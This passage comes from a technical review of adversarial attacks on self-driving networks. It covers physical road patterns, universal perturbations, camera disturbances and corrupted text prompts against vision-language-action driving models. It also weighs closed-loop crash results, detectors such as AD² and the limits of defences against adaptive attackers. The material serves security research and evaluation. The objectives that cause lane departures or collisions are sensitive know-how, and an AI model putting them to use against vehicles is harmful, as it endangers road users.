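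Zhou and colleagues went a little further in their physical experiments by printing the optimised image, recording new drives past it and scoring the steering networks on the new videos. The average error ranged from 4.86° to 26.44°. The new drives differed from the old ones in speed and exact position, but the billboard stood in the same place, and no self-driving car took part. This shows that a pattern can still work on a second drive through the same scene, but not that it would work in other scenes.

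Zhang and colleagues tested whether the patterns transfer between networks by applying those computed on CILRS to CILR, using the same clips. The two networks have closely related designs and learned from the same dataset, so this is about the easiest case for transfer. UniAda did better than DeepManeuver and Perturbation Attack on most clips, but Zhang and colleagues describe the transfer of all three as weak. The patterns evidently depend on details of the individual network. They may depend as much on details of the individual scene, but a transfer test cannot measure that.

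The experiments also include no defended networks, so they do not show how much adversarial training would reduce the effect. At about the same time, *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) presented what it calls a first step in adversarial training for end-to-end driving models.

Researchers have since tested newer planners in closed loop, but with other kinds of disturbance. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) reports that UniAD and VAD, another network that plans from camera images, drove well in ordinary traffic but much worse when surrounding cars behaved adversarially. The camera images contained no adversarial patterns. In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues exposed recent driving agents in Carla to blur caused by sound waves, electromagnetic interference, and small pixel changes that add ghost objects, without access to the agents' gradients.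 Neither set of results shows how well UniAda's patterns would work on unseen roads.

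## From wrong outputs to driving failures in closed-loop tests

UniAda's steering shifts come from offline tests. In a *closed-loop test*, the model's output moves the vehicle, so the next camera image depends on where the vehicle went. The system may then correct a large error before it does any harm, while a small error may lead to a crash.

### How a small error becomes a drift

A car travelling along a straight road at a constant 10 m/s (36 km/h) with a constant heading error of 3.5° drifts sideways at 10 × sin 3.5° ≈ 0.61 metres per second. If the lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 1.8 metres, the car has 0.85 metres to spare on each side and crosses the line after 1.4 seconds. At 20 frames per second, an error lasting one frame moves it only 3 centimetres.

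Whether the errors point the same way matters as much as their size. Twenty errors of 3.5° in random directions typically move the car about 14 centimetres in a second, because most cancel. If a universal perturbation pushes the output the same way on every frame, the errors add up instead.

So far nothing has corrected the drift. Now suppose the driving network notices the offset y and turns the car back by an angle k for every metre of it. With speed v and heading bias b, in radians, the offset changes at the rate

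dy/dt = v · (b − k · y).

The offset y stops growing when it reaches b/k. If k is 0.1 radians (5.7°) per metre, the car settles 0.61 metres off its path and stays in its lane. Once the bias ends, the offset shrinks by nearly two-thirds every second.

But the correction depends on the same perturbed images as the bias. If the perturbation also halves k, the car settles 1.22 metres off its path, which puts it over the line. An offline test can measure the bias but reveals little about the correction.

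A constant steering error is worse than a constant heading error because the car keeps turning. At 10 m/s, a car with axles 2.7 metres apart and front wheels off by 3.5° is 1.1 metres off its path after one second and about 4.5 metres off after two. Even a brief speed error can be serious if it comes at the wrong moment. At the same speed, braking half a second late adds 5 metres to the stopping distance, and no later correction can undo that.

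### Painted lines and the choice of objective

An early closed-loop study shows that a sum of steering errors can be misleading. In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019) modified the Carla simulator to paint black lines on its roads. Their main target was a conditional imitation network, a forerunner of the ones UniAda attacked. They could not compute gradients through the simulator, so they ran a simulated drive for each pattern and used the results to choose the next one.

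They compared three objectives for this search. The first was the sum of the steering angles while the lines were in view, maximised or minimised depending on the intended direction. The second was the distance between the car's path and its path on an unmarked road. The third was the sum of the absolute differences between the steering angles on the marked and unmarked roads. The table gives the share of 600 simulated drives that ended in the stated failure.

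| Objective | Left turn: opposite lane | Straight road: opposite lane | Right turn: collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of steering angles | 81.8% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| Path deviation | 35.4% | 76.2% | 24.0% |
| Absolute steering difference | 99.8% | 77.3% | 95.2% |

Each drive tested a pattern chosen by the search, so these figures show how often the search found harmful patterns, not how likely a painted line is to cause a crash.

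The sum of steering angles fails because at constant speed it roughly tracks the car's change of heading. A car that swerves into the opposite lane and then straightens has turned equally far in both directions, so its sum is close to that of a normal drive. The absolute difference counts both the swerve and the recovery. On the straight road, the network did straighten the car after it swerved, which Boloor and colleagues attribute to its training, which included randomly shifted starting positions.

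In the left turn, a successful pattern also changed the throttle and made the car go faster, although the objective covered only steering. This cross-task effect altered the car's position on the road, which the steering score did not capture. In the right turn, the lines changed the network's steering command from 0.58 right to 0.18 left. Boloor and colleagues traced the network's strongest responses back to the image and suspect that it responded to the lines as if they were a kerb.

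The lines stayed fixed on the road, so their appearance in the image changed as the car approached. They were also tailored to particular places, so the study shows that one physical pattern can cause a sustained error in a closed loop, but not that the same pattern would work elsewhere. The networks tested are long out of date.

### When the rest of the system overrules the network

Newer driving agents pass the network's output through further software before it reaches the wheels. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how this software affects an attack. They placed adversarial patches in Carla and ran three published agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, with their code unchanged. All three completed the test routes without infractions when there was no patch.

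Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three agents. With TCP, the patch stopped the car in three repeated trials, while a patch of random noise did not. Patches designed to steer the car off its route initially failed, although they misled the networks. TCP and NEAT predict waypoints, from which a controller calculates the steering. If the waypoints point too far away from the next GPS target on the route, a rule uses the target's direction instead. On a straight road, the patch shifted the waypoints predicted by TCP's network to the left, but the steering command did not turn the car left.

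With TCP's rules switched off, the patch caused a lane infraction. The patch still failed against NEAT, probably because of NEAT's controller. Wong and colleagues then bypassed the network and fed a constant wrong steering angle into each agent. Both cars left their lanes only when the rules were off. NEAT's different results in the two tests suggest that its controller damps a weak or brief error but follows a steady one. Wong and colleagues calculated that TCP's GPS rules alone make steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

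The steering patch attack is also a closed-loop counterpart to UniAda's joint attack, because its objective combined a target angle with a target speed and one patch had to work on many frames of the same location. The GPS rule protected only the direction, since a GPS position shows where the route leads but not whether the car has a reason to stop.

Wong and colleagues did not test the protection against an adaptive attack, because they assumed that the attacker knew the network but not the rules and could not alter the GPS signal. They also used only two locations, and their agents date from 2021 and 2022.

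### AD²: three camera disturbances in traffic

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, tested Transfuser and Interfuser, two agents that combine camera images with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances directly. Both agents drove a 1,130-metre route with dense traffic in Carla. Only Interfuser passes its plan through a safety controller that restricts the final commands. The blur, ghost objects and electromagnetic interference mentioned above affected only the cameras.

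The simulated sound waves blur the picture by disturbing the camera's image stabiliser. The ghost objects change each pixel value by at most 4 or 8, presumably on the 0-to-255 scale. The interference adds coloured strips at three levels of severity. The simulation ran at 20 steps per second, and Sahu and colleagues disturbed every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame.

None of these black-box attacks needs to query the driving agent, and none uses a universal perturbation. Blur applies the same operation to each image, but the resulting pixel changes depend on the scene. None is a joint attack either, because they were meant to disrupt driving in general, not to shift chosen outputs. The results therefore show how sensitive these agents are to bad images, but little about what an optimised universal pattern would do.

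The experiment uses the measures of the Carla Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving agents. *Route completion*, R, is the percentage of the route that the car covers before it gets stuck or runs out of time. The *infraction penalty*, P, starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. A collision with a pedestrian multiplies it by 0.5, one with a vehicle by 0.6 and one with a fixed object by 0.65. Running a red light multiplies it by 0.7 and missing a stop sign by 0.8. The *driving score* combines the two:

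driving score = R × P.

Without a disturbance, Transfuser scored 100. Interfuser scored 74.2 because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. Neither had a collision. The table gives the driving scores under attack, with the number of collisions in brackets.

| Disturbance | Transfuser, every frame | Transfuser, every 4th | Transfuser, every 11th | Interfuser, every frame | Interfuser, every 4th | Interfuser, every 11th |
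|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.1 (11) | 18.0 (3) | 36.0 (2) | 1.5 (2) | 26.1 (1) | 70.0 (0) |
| Ghost objects, ε = 4 | 23.4 (3) | 1.1 (7) | 60.0 (1) | 70.0 (0) | 70.0 (0) | 42.0 (1) |
| Ghost objects, ε = 8 | 5.4 (5) | 21.6 (3) | 60.0 (1) | 50.0 (1) | 35.0 (1) | 42.0 (1) |
| Interference, low | 13.0 (4) | 13.0 (4) | 60.0 (1) | 70.0 (0) | 100 (0) | 60.0 (1) |
| Interference, medium | 69.9 (0) | 100 (0) | 21.6 (3) | 100 (0) | 42.0 (1) | 70.0 (0) |
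| Interference, high | 0.3 (0) | 100 (0) | 21.6 (3) | 60.0 (1) | 12.6 (3) | 100 (0) |

Transfuser collided at least once in 14 of its 18 disturbed drives, including all six in which only every eleventh frame was disturbed. Disturbances that lasted a twentieth of a second and occurred less than twice per second were apparently enough to cause crashes. The drift calculation does not explain this, since one disturbed frame hardly moves the car. Brief errors probably matter most when the car has to react to traffic. Sahu and colleagues likewise suggest that the effect depends on whether the disturbance covers something critical in the scene.

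Interfuser collided in 10 of its 18 disturbed drives. Sahu and colleagues attribute its smaller loss of performance to its safety controller. This is plausible, but they did not test the agent without the controller, and Interfuser's slow driving may also have helped.

The individual scores are much less reliable than these totals. Each reflects the infractions of a single drive, and one collision with a car lowers a perfect score of 100 to 60. This may be why stronger interference sometimes did less damage, and why Interfuser scored higher in three disturbed drives than in its clean one. Small changes in control alter the later traffic, so two drives can turn out differently even under the same conditions. Each agent also had only one clean drive, so the experiment does not show how often the agents would crash without an attack.

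### What the driving measures hide

Transfuser's two lowest scores both round to zero, but they came from very different failures. With blur on every frame, the car covered 65% of the route, hit something 11 times and ran three red lights, endangering everyone nearby. With the strongest interference on every frame, it got stuck after about 3 metres without a recorded collision and was mainly an obstruction.

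Separating the score into its factors helps, but each factor is incomplete. Transfuser completed 100% of the route in the drive where it hit three things under blur on every fourth frame. The car that hardly moved had a perfect infraction penalty of 1.0. A collision count is also not adjusted for distance, and a car that stops early has fewer chances to hit anything.

The penalty is also a crude measure of collision severity. Transfuser's three collisions under blur on every fourth frame gave a penalty of 0.18, which is possible only if the car hit two vehicles and a pedestrian. Three collisions with vehicles would give 0.216. The resulting driving scores, 18.0 and 21.6, differ little, and neither depends on the speed of impact.

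Average distance from the lane centre can be even more misleading. Transfuser averaged 0.13 metres from the centre in the drive with the pedestrian collision and 0.23 metres in its clean drive, so the attack appeared to improve its driving by this measure. A closed-loop test therefore needs to report at least route completion and infractions by type, from several drives under each condition.

### How the AD² detector works

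Sahu and colleagues also built a detector, AD², that checks camera images before the driving agent uses them. It takes the current and previous frames from the left, centre and right cameras, and a small network reduces each image to 64 numbers. One attention module compares the three overlapping views, and another compares the current frames with the previous ones. A final layer labels the current frames as clean, blurred, altered by ghost objects or affected by interference. AD² needs no access to the driving network, unlike detectors that compare the outputs of several tasks.

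AD² was trained on 11,210 pairs of successive frames and tested on 4,450 pairs from another route. Its reported accuracy was 100%, with no missed attacks and no false alarms among 1,780 clean pairs. CyberDet, an older detector, reached 98.1% and raised a false alarm on 2.5% of clean pairs. On a workstation graphics card, AD² took 0.16 milliseconds per pair and CyberDet took 0.26, both well under the 50 milliseconds between frames.

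A test with no false alarms on 1,780 clean pairs is still statistically compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.17%, if the pairs were independent. At 20 frames per second, that rate would produce about 120 false alarms per hour. A car that stopped at each one would be unusable, so a practical system would need a far larger test or a rule that requires several alarms in a row before stopping.

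The more serious problem is that AD² was trained on the same three disturbances it later had to recognise. When Sahu and colleagues tried to detect attacks as unusual images, without training on them, blur was partly separable from clean images, but ghost objects and interference were not. The experiment does not show that AD² would detect a new kind of attack. A universal perturbation might be particularly hard to detect by comparing two frames over time, because both contain the same pattern.

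Sahu and colleagues also did not test an adaptive attack. They argue that evading the detector would require very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, but an attacker who can change the digital image directly would not need them. They did not test the detector in a closed-loop drive, and they leave the car's response to an alarm, such as a safe stop, to future work. Module-wise adversarial training, by contrast, has been tested in Carla.

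### Vision-language-action models and recent planners

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and text as input and produces a driving trajectory and sometimes a written explanation. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) tested two such NVIDIA models, Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5, in closed loop on 50 simulated clips. It left the images clean and corrupted the text prompt with changed capitals, scrambled words and wrong characters. At each step, the model received one random corruption, with no search for a harmful one.

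An attack succeeded if the car strayed further from the reference path than in a clean drive, by more than a threshold on average over several consecutive steps. Attacks succeeded on 72% of clips for Alpamayo 1 and 48% for Alpamayo 1.5. For Alpamayo 1, the successful attacks covered 36 clips but added only about three or four collisions, so most of the deviations did not lead to a crash.

In offline tests, the trajectory attack succeeded on only 33.6% of samples for Alpamayo 1 and 11.5% for Alpamayo 1.5, even with up to 100 attempts per sample. Success rates were higher in closed-loop tests, as expected if small errors accumulate, but the two tests used different data and different definitions of success. Random variation in the simulator may also explain some of the closed-loop successes. Subtracting a single clean drive as a baseline does not remove this variation, because a second clean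 drive could also stray further than the first. Comparing pairs of clean drives would show how often that happens.

Alpamayo 1.5 often left the road even without an attack, and it did so less under some corrupted prompts. Teymoorianfard and colleagues don't count this as an improvement, because a disturbance can shift an already failing car from one kind of failure to another.

Changes in the written reasoning correlated only weakly with changes in the trajectory, so an unchanged explanation is poor evidence that the planned path is unchanged. A simple filter that standardises the text and corrects misspelled words reduced the attacks' success rates, but it cannot help against altered images.

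Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, report that their image attack substantially degrades both vision-language-action models and modular end-to-end agents in closed-loop simulation. The attack distorts features inside the model's Transformer, the attention-based network on which later planning depends, instead of targeting steering or speed, so it could disturb several outputs together. However, it isn't universal because its changes are specific to each image.

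*Off the Rails* (2026) tests a white-box image attack on four recent planners with NAVSIM, a benchmark that simulates each planned trajectory for a few seconds. The attack's objective combines several dangerous behaviours: driving forward aggressively, moving towards the road boundary and braking suddenly. It lowered the planners' scores by 39.8% to 80.1% and caused collisions in 25.8% to 50.7% of cases. An earlier attack with the same search method and budget (8/255) lowered the scores by only 16% to 34%, so the choice of objective again made a large difference. However, NAVSIM does not give the planner new images as the simulated car moves, so these collision rates do not account for any recovery the planner might have made.

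## OmniDet and BiTAA: how damage spreads between perception tasks

A driving score combines errors from every stage between the camera and the wheels. A multi-task perception network allows a closer look, because an experimenter can attack one output and measure the damage to the others. Sobh and colleagues did this in 2021 with a network they derived from OmniDet. The network is dated, but its four tasks share one encoder, whereas the later joint attacks on detection and depth used separate networks.

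### One task attacked, four tasks measured

The network has a ResNet-18 encoder (a small standard image network) and one head each for distance, semantic segmentation, motion and object detection. Sobh and colleagues trained it on about 8,000 fisheye images from the public WoodScape dataset and attacked 100 randomly chosen test images. They computed a new perturbation for each image and each task, so their results don't cover universal perturbations or joint attacks.

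Each task faced white-box and black-box attacks, each in untargeted and targeted versions. An untargeted attack pushes the output away from the original in any direction. The targeted attacks were designed to cause specific errors, such as making near surfaces look far away, removing vehicles or road from the segmentation, or making moving objects look static.

The score for segmentation and motion is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, this is the number of pixels in both the prediction and the label divided by the number in at least one of them, and the results are averaged over classes. The detection score is mean average precision (mAP), which is high when a detector finds most objects with few false alarms. The table gives the relative change in these scores under the untargeted white-box attacks. The distance column gives the root-mean-square difference between the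 network's outputs on the attacked and clean images, so zero means no effect.

| Task attacked | Distance error | Segmentation | Motion | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.126 | −14.0% | −3.1% | −13.4% |
| Segmentation | 0.032 | −86.8% | −5.0% | −37.6% |
| Motion | 0.018 | −11.1% | −25.9% | −18.9% |
| Detection | 0.012 | −5.1% | −2.1% | −39.8% |

The attack on segmentation cut segmentation mIoU from 0.499 to about 0.07 and hurt detection nearly as much as the attack on detection did. The detection attack, however, reduced segmentation performance by only 5.1%. When an attack ruins one output and spares another, the two disagree, and *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses this kind of inconsistency as a sign of an attack.

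Motion lost no more than 5.0% in any attack on another task. Sobh and colleagues explain that the motion head compares two successive frames, of which they perturbed only one. A universal perturbation would be present in both frames, so the head would have no clean frame. Its small losses here are therefore weak evidence of how well it would perform under a universal perturbation.

### Why segmentation attacks hurt detection more than the reverse

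The asymmetry may come partly from the attacks' different targets. The segmentation attack targets the class of every pixel, including pixels of the vehicles and pedestrians that the detector is meant to find. The detection attack targets only the confidence that an object is present, so it can succeed without disturbing the features for road, lanes and kerbs, which are three of the seven segmentation classes.

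The attacks also differed in strength, because Sobh and colleagues set no common perturbation budget. They used the same learning rate for all white-box attacks, but the update they describe is proportional to the gradient, so a task with steeper gradients receives a larger perturbation. Segmentation may have lost 86.8% because it is fragile or because its attack changed the images more, so the table does not rank the tasks by robustness.

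One way to account for an attack's strength is to divide the damage to the other task by the damage to the attacked task. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of adversarial attacks, similarly describes transfer as the performance loss on the new model relative to the loss on the source model. The next table gives the ratio between tasks for all four kinds of attack.

| Attack | Loss in segmentation and detection when segmentation is the target | Ratio | Loss in detection and segmentation when detection is the target | Ratio |
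|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, untargeted | 86.8%, 37.6% | 0.43 | 39.8%, 5.1% | 0.13 |
| White-box, targeted | 32.0%, 21.3% | 0.67 | 71.9%, 15.0% | 0.21 |
| Black-box, untargeted | 26.1%, 6.7% | 0.26 | 39.4%, 12.5% | 0.32 |
| Black-box, targeted | 16.1%, unclear | – | 34.4%, 11.6% | 0.34 |

(The unclear entry appears in the paper as a gain of 9.2%, perhaps because of a missing minus sign.)

The asymmetry remains after this correction in both white-box attacks, but it reverses slightly in the untargeted black-box attack. It therefore depends on which perturbations the search finds and is not a fixed property of the network. The ratio is a rough correction, because it assumes that damage to the two tasks grows in proportion. It would be better to compare attacks at the point where each has damaged its target task by the same amount. Sobh and colleagues plot how the scores fall step by step,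 but their table gives a single value for each attack.

Detection may also be sensitive to almost any change in the image. The targeted black-box attack on motion lowered motion performance by 13.9%, segmentation by 24.6% and detection by 34.7%. The black-box perturbations were reportedly larger than the white-box ones, and the motion head still had its clean frame. The detector may have performed worse simply because the image was noisy. Random noise of the same size would have been a useful control, since only damage beyond what the noise causes shows that the tasks share a weakness.

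### A blur that protects segmentation and harms detection

Sobh and colleagues tested one simple defence, a light Gaussian blur that averages each pixel with its neighbours before the image enters the network. Adversarial perturbations often consist of fine detail, and the blur removes much of it. The table compares two untargeted white-box attacks with and without the blur.

| Input | Distance error | Segmentation | Motion | Detection |
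|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image, blurred | 0.026 | −4.4% | −2.6% | −34.3% |
| Attack on segmentation | 0.032 | −86.8% | −5.0% | −37.6% |
| Same attack, blurred | 0.028 | −14.2% | −3.5% | −30.1% |
| Attack on motion | 0.018 | −11.1% | −25.9% | −18.9% |
| Same attack, blurred | 0.027 | −7.3% | −9.2% | −23.1% |

The blur is a good defence for segmentation, where it reduced the loss from 86.8% to 14.2%. But a vehicle that blurs every frame would lose about a third of its detection score even when nobody is attacking. Across all 16 attacks, blurring improved segmentation in 13 cases and motion in nine, but detection in only five and distance in four.

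After the eight white-box attacks, detection on the blurred images was 23.1% to 33.2% below its normal level, compared with 34.3% below on blurred clean images. The differences may be noise from a small test, but the results suggest that the blur itself caused most of the remaining loss. Training the network on blurred images might reduce this loss, but Sobh and colleagues do not report testing this.

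None of the attacks accounted for the blur either. An adaptive attack could compute gradients through the blur and search for smoother patterns that survive it, so the 14.2% measures the defence only against an attacker who does not expect it.

### BiTAA: one altered object for two networks

In *BiTAA*, Zhang, Zhou and Yin (2025) attacked object detection and depth estimation jointly. They perturbed a three-dimensional model of a car instead of a single image. The model uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents the car as a cloud of soft, coloured blobs. Fourteen numbers describe each blob's position, opacity, size, orientation and colour. A renderer turns the cloud into an image from any viewpoint, and gradients can pass back through the renderer to the blobs.

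The attack changes these numbers once, and the altered car then appears in every view. Unlike Sobh and colleagues' perturbations, the attack reuses one change to an object across viewpoints. It is not a universal perturbation, because the pixel changes differ from view to view.

The objective adds a detection loss, a depth loss and penalties that keep the car's shape and colour close to the original. Leaving out a small constant and the random image changes used to make the attack sturdier, the detection loss is

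L_det = average over views of −log(1 − p),

where p is the detector's highest confidence that the image contains a vehicle. The loss is 2.30 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.11 at a confidence of 0.1, so the search concentrates on views in which the detector is still sure. The depth loss is

L_dep = average over views and object pixels of [log(d/d₀) − sβ]²,

where d is the estimated depth after the attack and d₀ the estimate before it. The attacker chooses the direction s (+1 for further away, −1 for nearer) and the size β. With β = 0.1, a car that the network places at 20 metres should appear at 22.1 metres for s = +1 and at 18.1 metres for s = −1. In tests with β between 0 and 0.1, the average shift followed the chosen value almost exactly.

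BiTAA targets three detectors, Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN and SSD, and three depth networks, Monodepth2, DPT-Large and Depth Anything V1. All are standard models from before 2025, trained separately, with no shared encoder. Damage can therefore spread between them only because they rely on similar visual cues, though similar backbones may help. In the OmniDet-derived network, the heads also use the same features. This might increase the spread, or the extra tasks might make the network more robust. Comparing the two papers cannot show which is the case because their attacks, data and scores all differ.

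In the main comparison, the joint attack severely damaged detection, lowering mAP from 74.68% to 15.03%, but increased depth error only slightly. (The paper's discussion gives the lower mAP as 6.05%, but its introduction and results table both give 15.03%.) Zhang, Zhou and Yin measure depth error by absolute relative error (AbsRel), the average of |d − d_true|/d_true, where d is the predicted distance and d_true is the true distance. AbsRel rose from 0.1878 to 0.1989, or from 18.8% to 19.9% of the true distance.

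BiTAA did more damage on both tasks than eight older attacks that each had a single objective. The strongest of the five detection attacks left an mAP of 28.24%, and the strongest of the three depth attacks raised AbsRel to 0.1952. This does not show that adding depth helped the attack on detection, because BiTAA could change every property of the blobs, while some of the older attacks, such as FCA, change only a vehicle's camouflage. Running BiTAA's search against detection alone in the same comparison would have isolated the effect of the second objective.

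### Does damage travel further from detection to depth?

To measure cross-task effects, Zhang, Zhou and Yin switched off one of the two losses and scored both tasks. They call their measure the task-normalised relative change (TNR):

TNR_det = (mAP_clean − mAP_attacked) / mAP_clean

TNR_depth = (AbsRel_attacked − AbsRel_clean) / AbsRel_clean.

In each cell of the table, the first number is how much an attack on the detector increases depth error, and the second is how much an attack on the depth network reduces detection performance.

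| Detector | DPT-Large | Monodepth2 | Depth Anything V1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 22.8% / 1.5% | 9.1% / 0.8% | 9.7% / 7.4% |
| Mask R-CNN | 31.4% / 2.1% | 19.1% / 0.9% | 33.7% / 5.9% |
| SSD | 11.1% / 19.0% | 6.6% / 3.9% | 10.5% / 8.9% |

Transfer averages 17.1% from detection to depth and 5.6% from depth to detection, and it is larger from detection to depth in eight of the nine pairs. Zhang, Zhou and Yin conclude that transfer is about three times as strong in that direction. They suggest that attacks on a detector change outlines and shading that depth networks also use. They also suggest that SSD is more vulnerable to depth attacks because it relies more on texture and edges.

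The factor of three depends heavily on the units, because one TNR measures the growth of an error and the other the decline of a score. A small error can grow by a large percentage, while a score can lose at most 100%. Suppose the clean mAP is 74.68%, as in the main comparison. A relative loss of 5.6% lowers it by 4.2 points, so the shortfall from a perfect score grows from 25.3 to 29.5 points. This is a 16.5% increase, almost the same as the 17.1% for depth. However, the transfer tables do not give the clean scores, so the size of the asymmetry is uncertain. The paper's ablation tests imply a clean mAP of about 50%, and at that level the shortfall would grow by 5.6% and the factor of three would remain.

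The older attacks in the main comparison show the opposite pattern. The five detection attacks raised AbsRel by only 0.3% on average, while the three depth attacks lowered mAP by 20.7%. The depth attacks raised AbsRel by just 2.8%, so by these measures they harmed detection far more than depth estimation, their intended target. A depth attack can evidently disrupt a detector, and an average over BiTAA's own perturbations does not establish a general rule about the two tasks.

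TNR also leaves out the damage to the attacked task. If the detection-only searches were more thorough than the depth-only ones, they would cause more cross-task damage for that reason alone. The ratio used above for Sobh and colleagues' results would help, but it can't be calculated from the transfer tables, which contain only the effects on the other task.

The detection-only attacks raised the depth error by 17.1%, nearly three times the 5.9% rise from the joint attack in the main comparison. The clean baselines may differ, but the depth loss may explain the gap. It targets a shift of a chosen size and penalises overshooting as much as undershooting, so adding it can limit the depth error. AbsRel is also an imperfect measure of this attack, since a shift in the chosen direction reduces the error wherever the clean estimate was wrong in the opposite direction. Finding the worst possible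 depth error would require an objective that maximises it.

All these tests used the same fixed set of views for the search and the scoring, so they do not show how the networks would respond to the altered car from new viewpoints. UniAda's results on the clips it optimised have the same limitation. Zhang, Zhou and Yin also photographed a small model car and show four views in which the detector loses confidence or detects an umbrella, a bicycle or a sink. They give no success rate for the photographs.

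### A texture tested in new places

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about reuse in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization*. They optimised one car texture at 60 locations in the Carla simulator and tested it at 20 others, with many viewpoints and four lighting conditions at each location. This is closer to the original test of universal perturbations on unseen images, although the texture covers only the car. *ATTA* (2023) proposed a single universal patch to mislead several of a driving system's perception models at once.

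Liu and colleagues compared a texture aimed only at detectors with textures aimed at a detector and a second task. The table gives average precision (AP) for Swin-T, the detector included in every search, and intersection over union (IoU) for KNet, a segmentation network. The depth error is the change from the depth estimated for a normal car. It has no stated unit, so its values can be compared only with each other.

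| Objective | Detection (AP) | Segmentation (IoU) | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.8 | 83.8 | – |
| Detection only | 41.5 | 71.4 | 7.9 |
| Detection and segmentation, equal weights | 57.1 | 59.4 | – |
| Detection and segmentation, aligned gradients | 46.6 | 37.9 | – |
| Detection and depth, equal weights | 64.5 | – | 20.4 |
| Detection and depth, aligned gradients | 46.1 | – | 56.7 |

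The detection-only texture had a moderate cross-task effect on KNet, but the effect varied widely between segmentation networks. The texture lowered IoU by 5% for SAN and by 36% for MaskFormer. A cross-task effect measured on one pair of networks may therefore be a poor predictor of the effect on another pair.

Targeting the second task as well as the first did much more damage to the second and somewhat less to the first. With aligned gradients, the joint attack on detection and segmentation left Swin-T with an AP of 46.6, compared with 41.5 after the detection-only attack. This fits the linear example, in which a second objective can weaken the attack on the first, but contrasts with UniAda, whose joint attack beat the single-task one. The comparison is imperfect because the detection-only search used a second detector, YOLOv3, whereas the joint searches used a network for the other task.

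The attacks on detection and depth share a limited surface, so their gradients can conflict. For example, if the detection gradient has length 10, the depth gradient has length 1, and the angle between them is 120°, a small step along their sum improves the attack on detection but weakens the attack on depth, because the detection gradient outweighs the depth gradient in the depth direction (10 × cos 120° + 1 = −4). Before adding the gradients, Liu and colleagues make them perpendicular and equally long, separately for each small patch of the texture. In this example, a small step along the new sum improves both attacks. Their method also gives more weight to networks that are still hard to fool.

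In both joint attacks, this search damaged both tasks more than the equal-weight search did. Much of the apparent conflict between the tasks therefore came from the equal-weight search, not the networks, just as UniEqual made MotionTransformer's speed output look robust. A developer who tested only with equal weights would have recorded a depth error of 20.4, although the same kind of texture can cause an error of 56.7.

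Liu and colleagues penalise abrupt colour changes in the texture so that it still works at different distances and angles. Without this penalty, the detection attack's success rate against convolutional detectors that the search had not used fell from 82.1% to 67.9%. An effective perturbation does not have to consist of the fine detail that Sobh and colleagues' light blur removes, although nobody tested a blur on this texture.

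Liu and colleagues say their textures deceive two tasks simultaneously, but they report a separate average for each task. As with UniAda, these averages don't show how often both tasks fail on the same image. *One Object, Multiple Lies* (Zhao et al., 2025) uses the stricter every-task criterion for vision-language models, counting an attack as a success only if the model misclassifies the target object in all four tasks. It would be easy to count joint failures of detection and segmentation on a road image in the same way.

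### Attacking features instead of outputs

An attacker can also disturb the features that the outputs depend on, without targeting the outputs themselves. *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (2019) proposes flattening an intermediate feature map by reducing the standard deviation of its values as much as possible. A strong response at one point in the map usually means the network has found something useful there, such as an edge or a wheel. If the responses become nearly equal, any task that relies on them loses information, whatever kind of output it produces.

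Liu and colleagues include a similar term in their attack on detectors. Removing it lowered the success rate from 82.1% to 68.8% against unseen convolutional detectors and from 80.0% to 64.9% against Transformer-based detectors. They left the term out of their attack on the depth network, arguing that depth estimation depends mainly on the broad layout of a scene and recovers from local disturbances, but they give no figures for this. If they are right, flattening local features would be a poor way to test a depth head.

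The approach matters most where several tasks share one encoder. *VEAttack* (2025) attacks only the image encoder of a vision-language model. It lowered the model's image-captioning score by 93.9% and its score on a set of questions about images by 62.8%. A conventional attack aimed at a different set of questions lowered the same two scores by 49.4% and 29.2%. Testing with a single-task attack can therefore greatly underestimate how much a perturbation of the shared features would harm the other tasks.

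These figures come from general image tasks, not from driving. The corresponding test on Sobh and colleagues' network would target the ResNet-18 features with one perturbation, reuse it on unseen road images and measure the performance of all four heads. The motion head would then receive two perturbed frames, and its performance loss might be much larger than the 5.0% in the original experiment.

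## Whether more tasks make a network harder to attack

Extra heads seem to give an attacker more to break if one perturbation of the shared features can reach them all. But Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) argued in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* that a network becomes harder to attack as it learns more tasks. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022) replied in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* that blindly adding tasks gives a false sense of robustness. Both teams tested networks that are now dated, but designers of driving networks still have to choose which tasks to train together.

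### How the gradients of several tasks cancel

Mao and colleagues define a network's vulnerability as the largest change in its loss that a permitted perturbation can cause, averaged over images. A small perturbation changes the loss almost linearly, so if the budget ε limits the perturbation's Euclidean length, the largest change is about ε times the length of the loss gradient with respect to the image.

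For M tasks, they take the average of the M task losses. The gradient R of this average loss is the average of the task gradients r₁ to r_M, and its squared length is

‖R‖² = (1/M²) · [ Σᵢ ‖rᵢ‖² + 2 · Σᵢ Σⱼ﹤ᵢ rᵢ · rⱼ ].

If every task gradient has length g and the gradients are uncorrelated, the products rᵢ · rⱼ average zero. The first sum is then M · g² and the second vanishes, so ‖R‖² = g²/M and R has a typical length of g/√M. The first-order effect of the attack is half as large with four tasks as with one, and a quarter as large with sixteen. But if all the gradients point the same way, R is identical to each of them, and adding tasks does not reduce the effect.

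The general theorem covers the cases in between. It assumes that the task gradients are identically distributed with mean zero, and it gives

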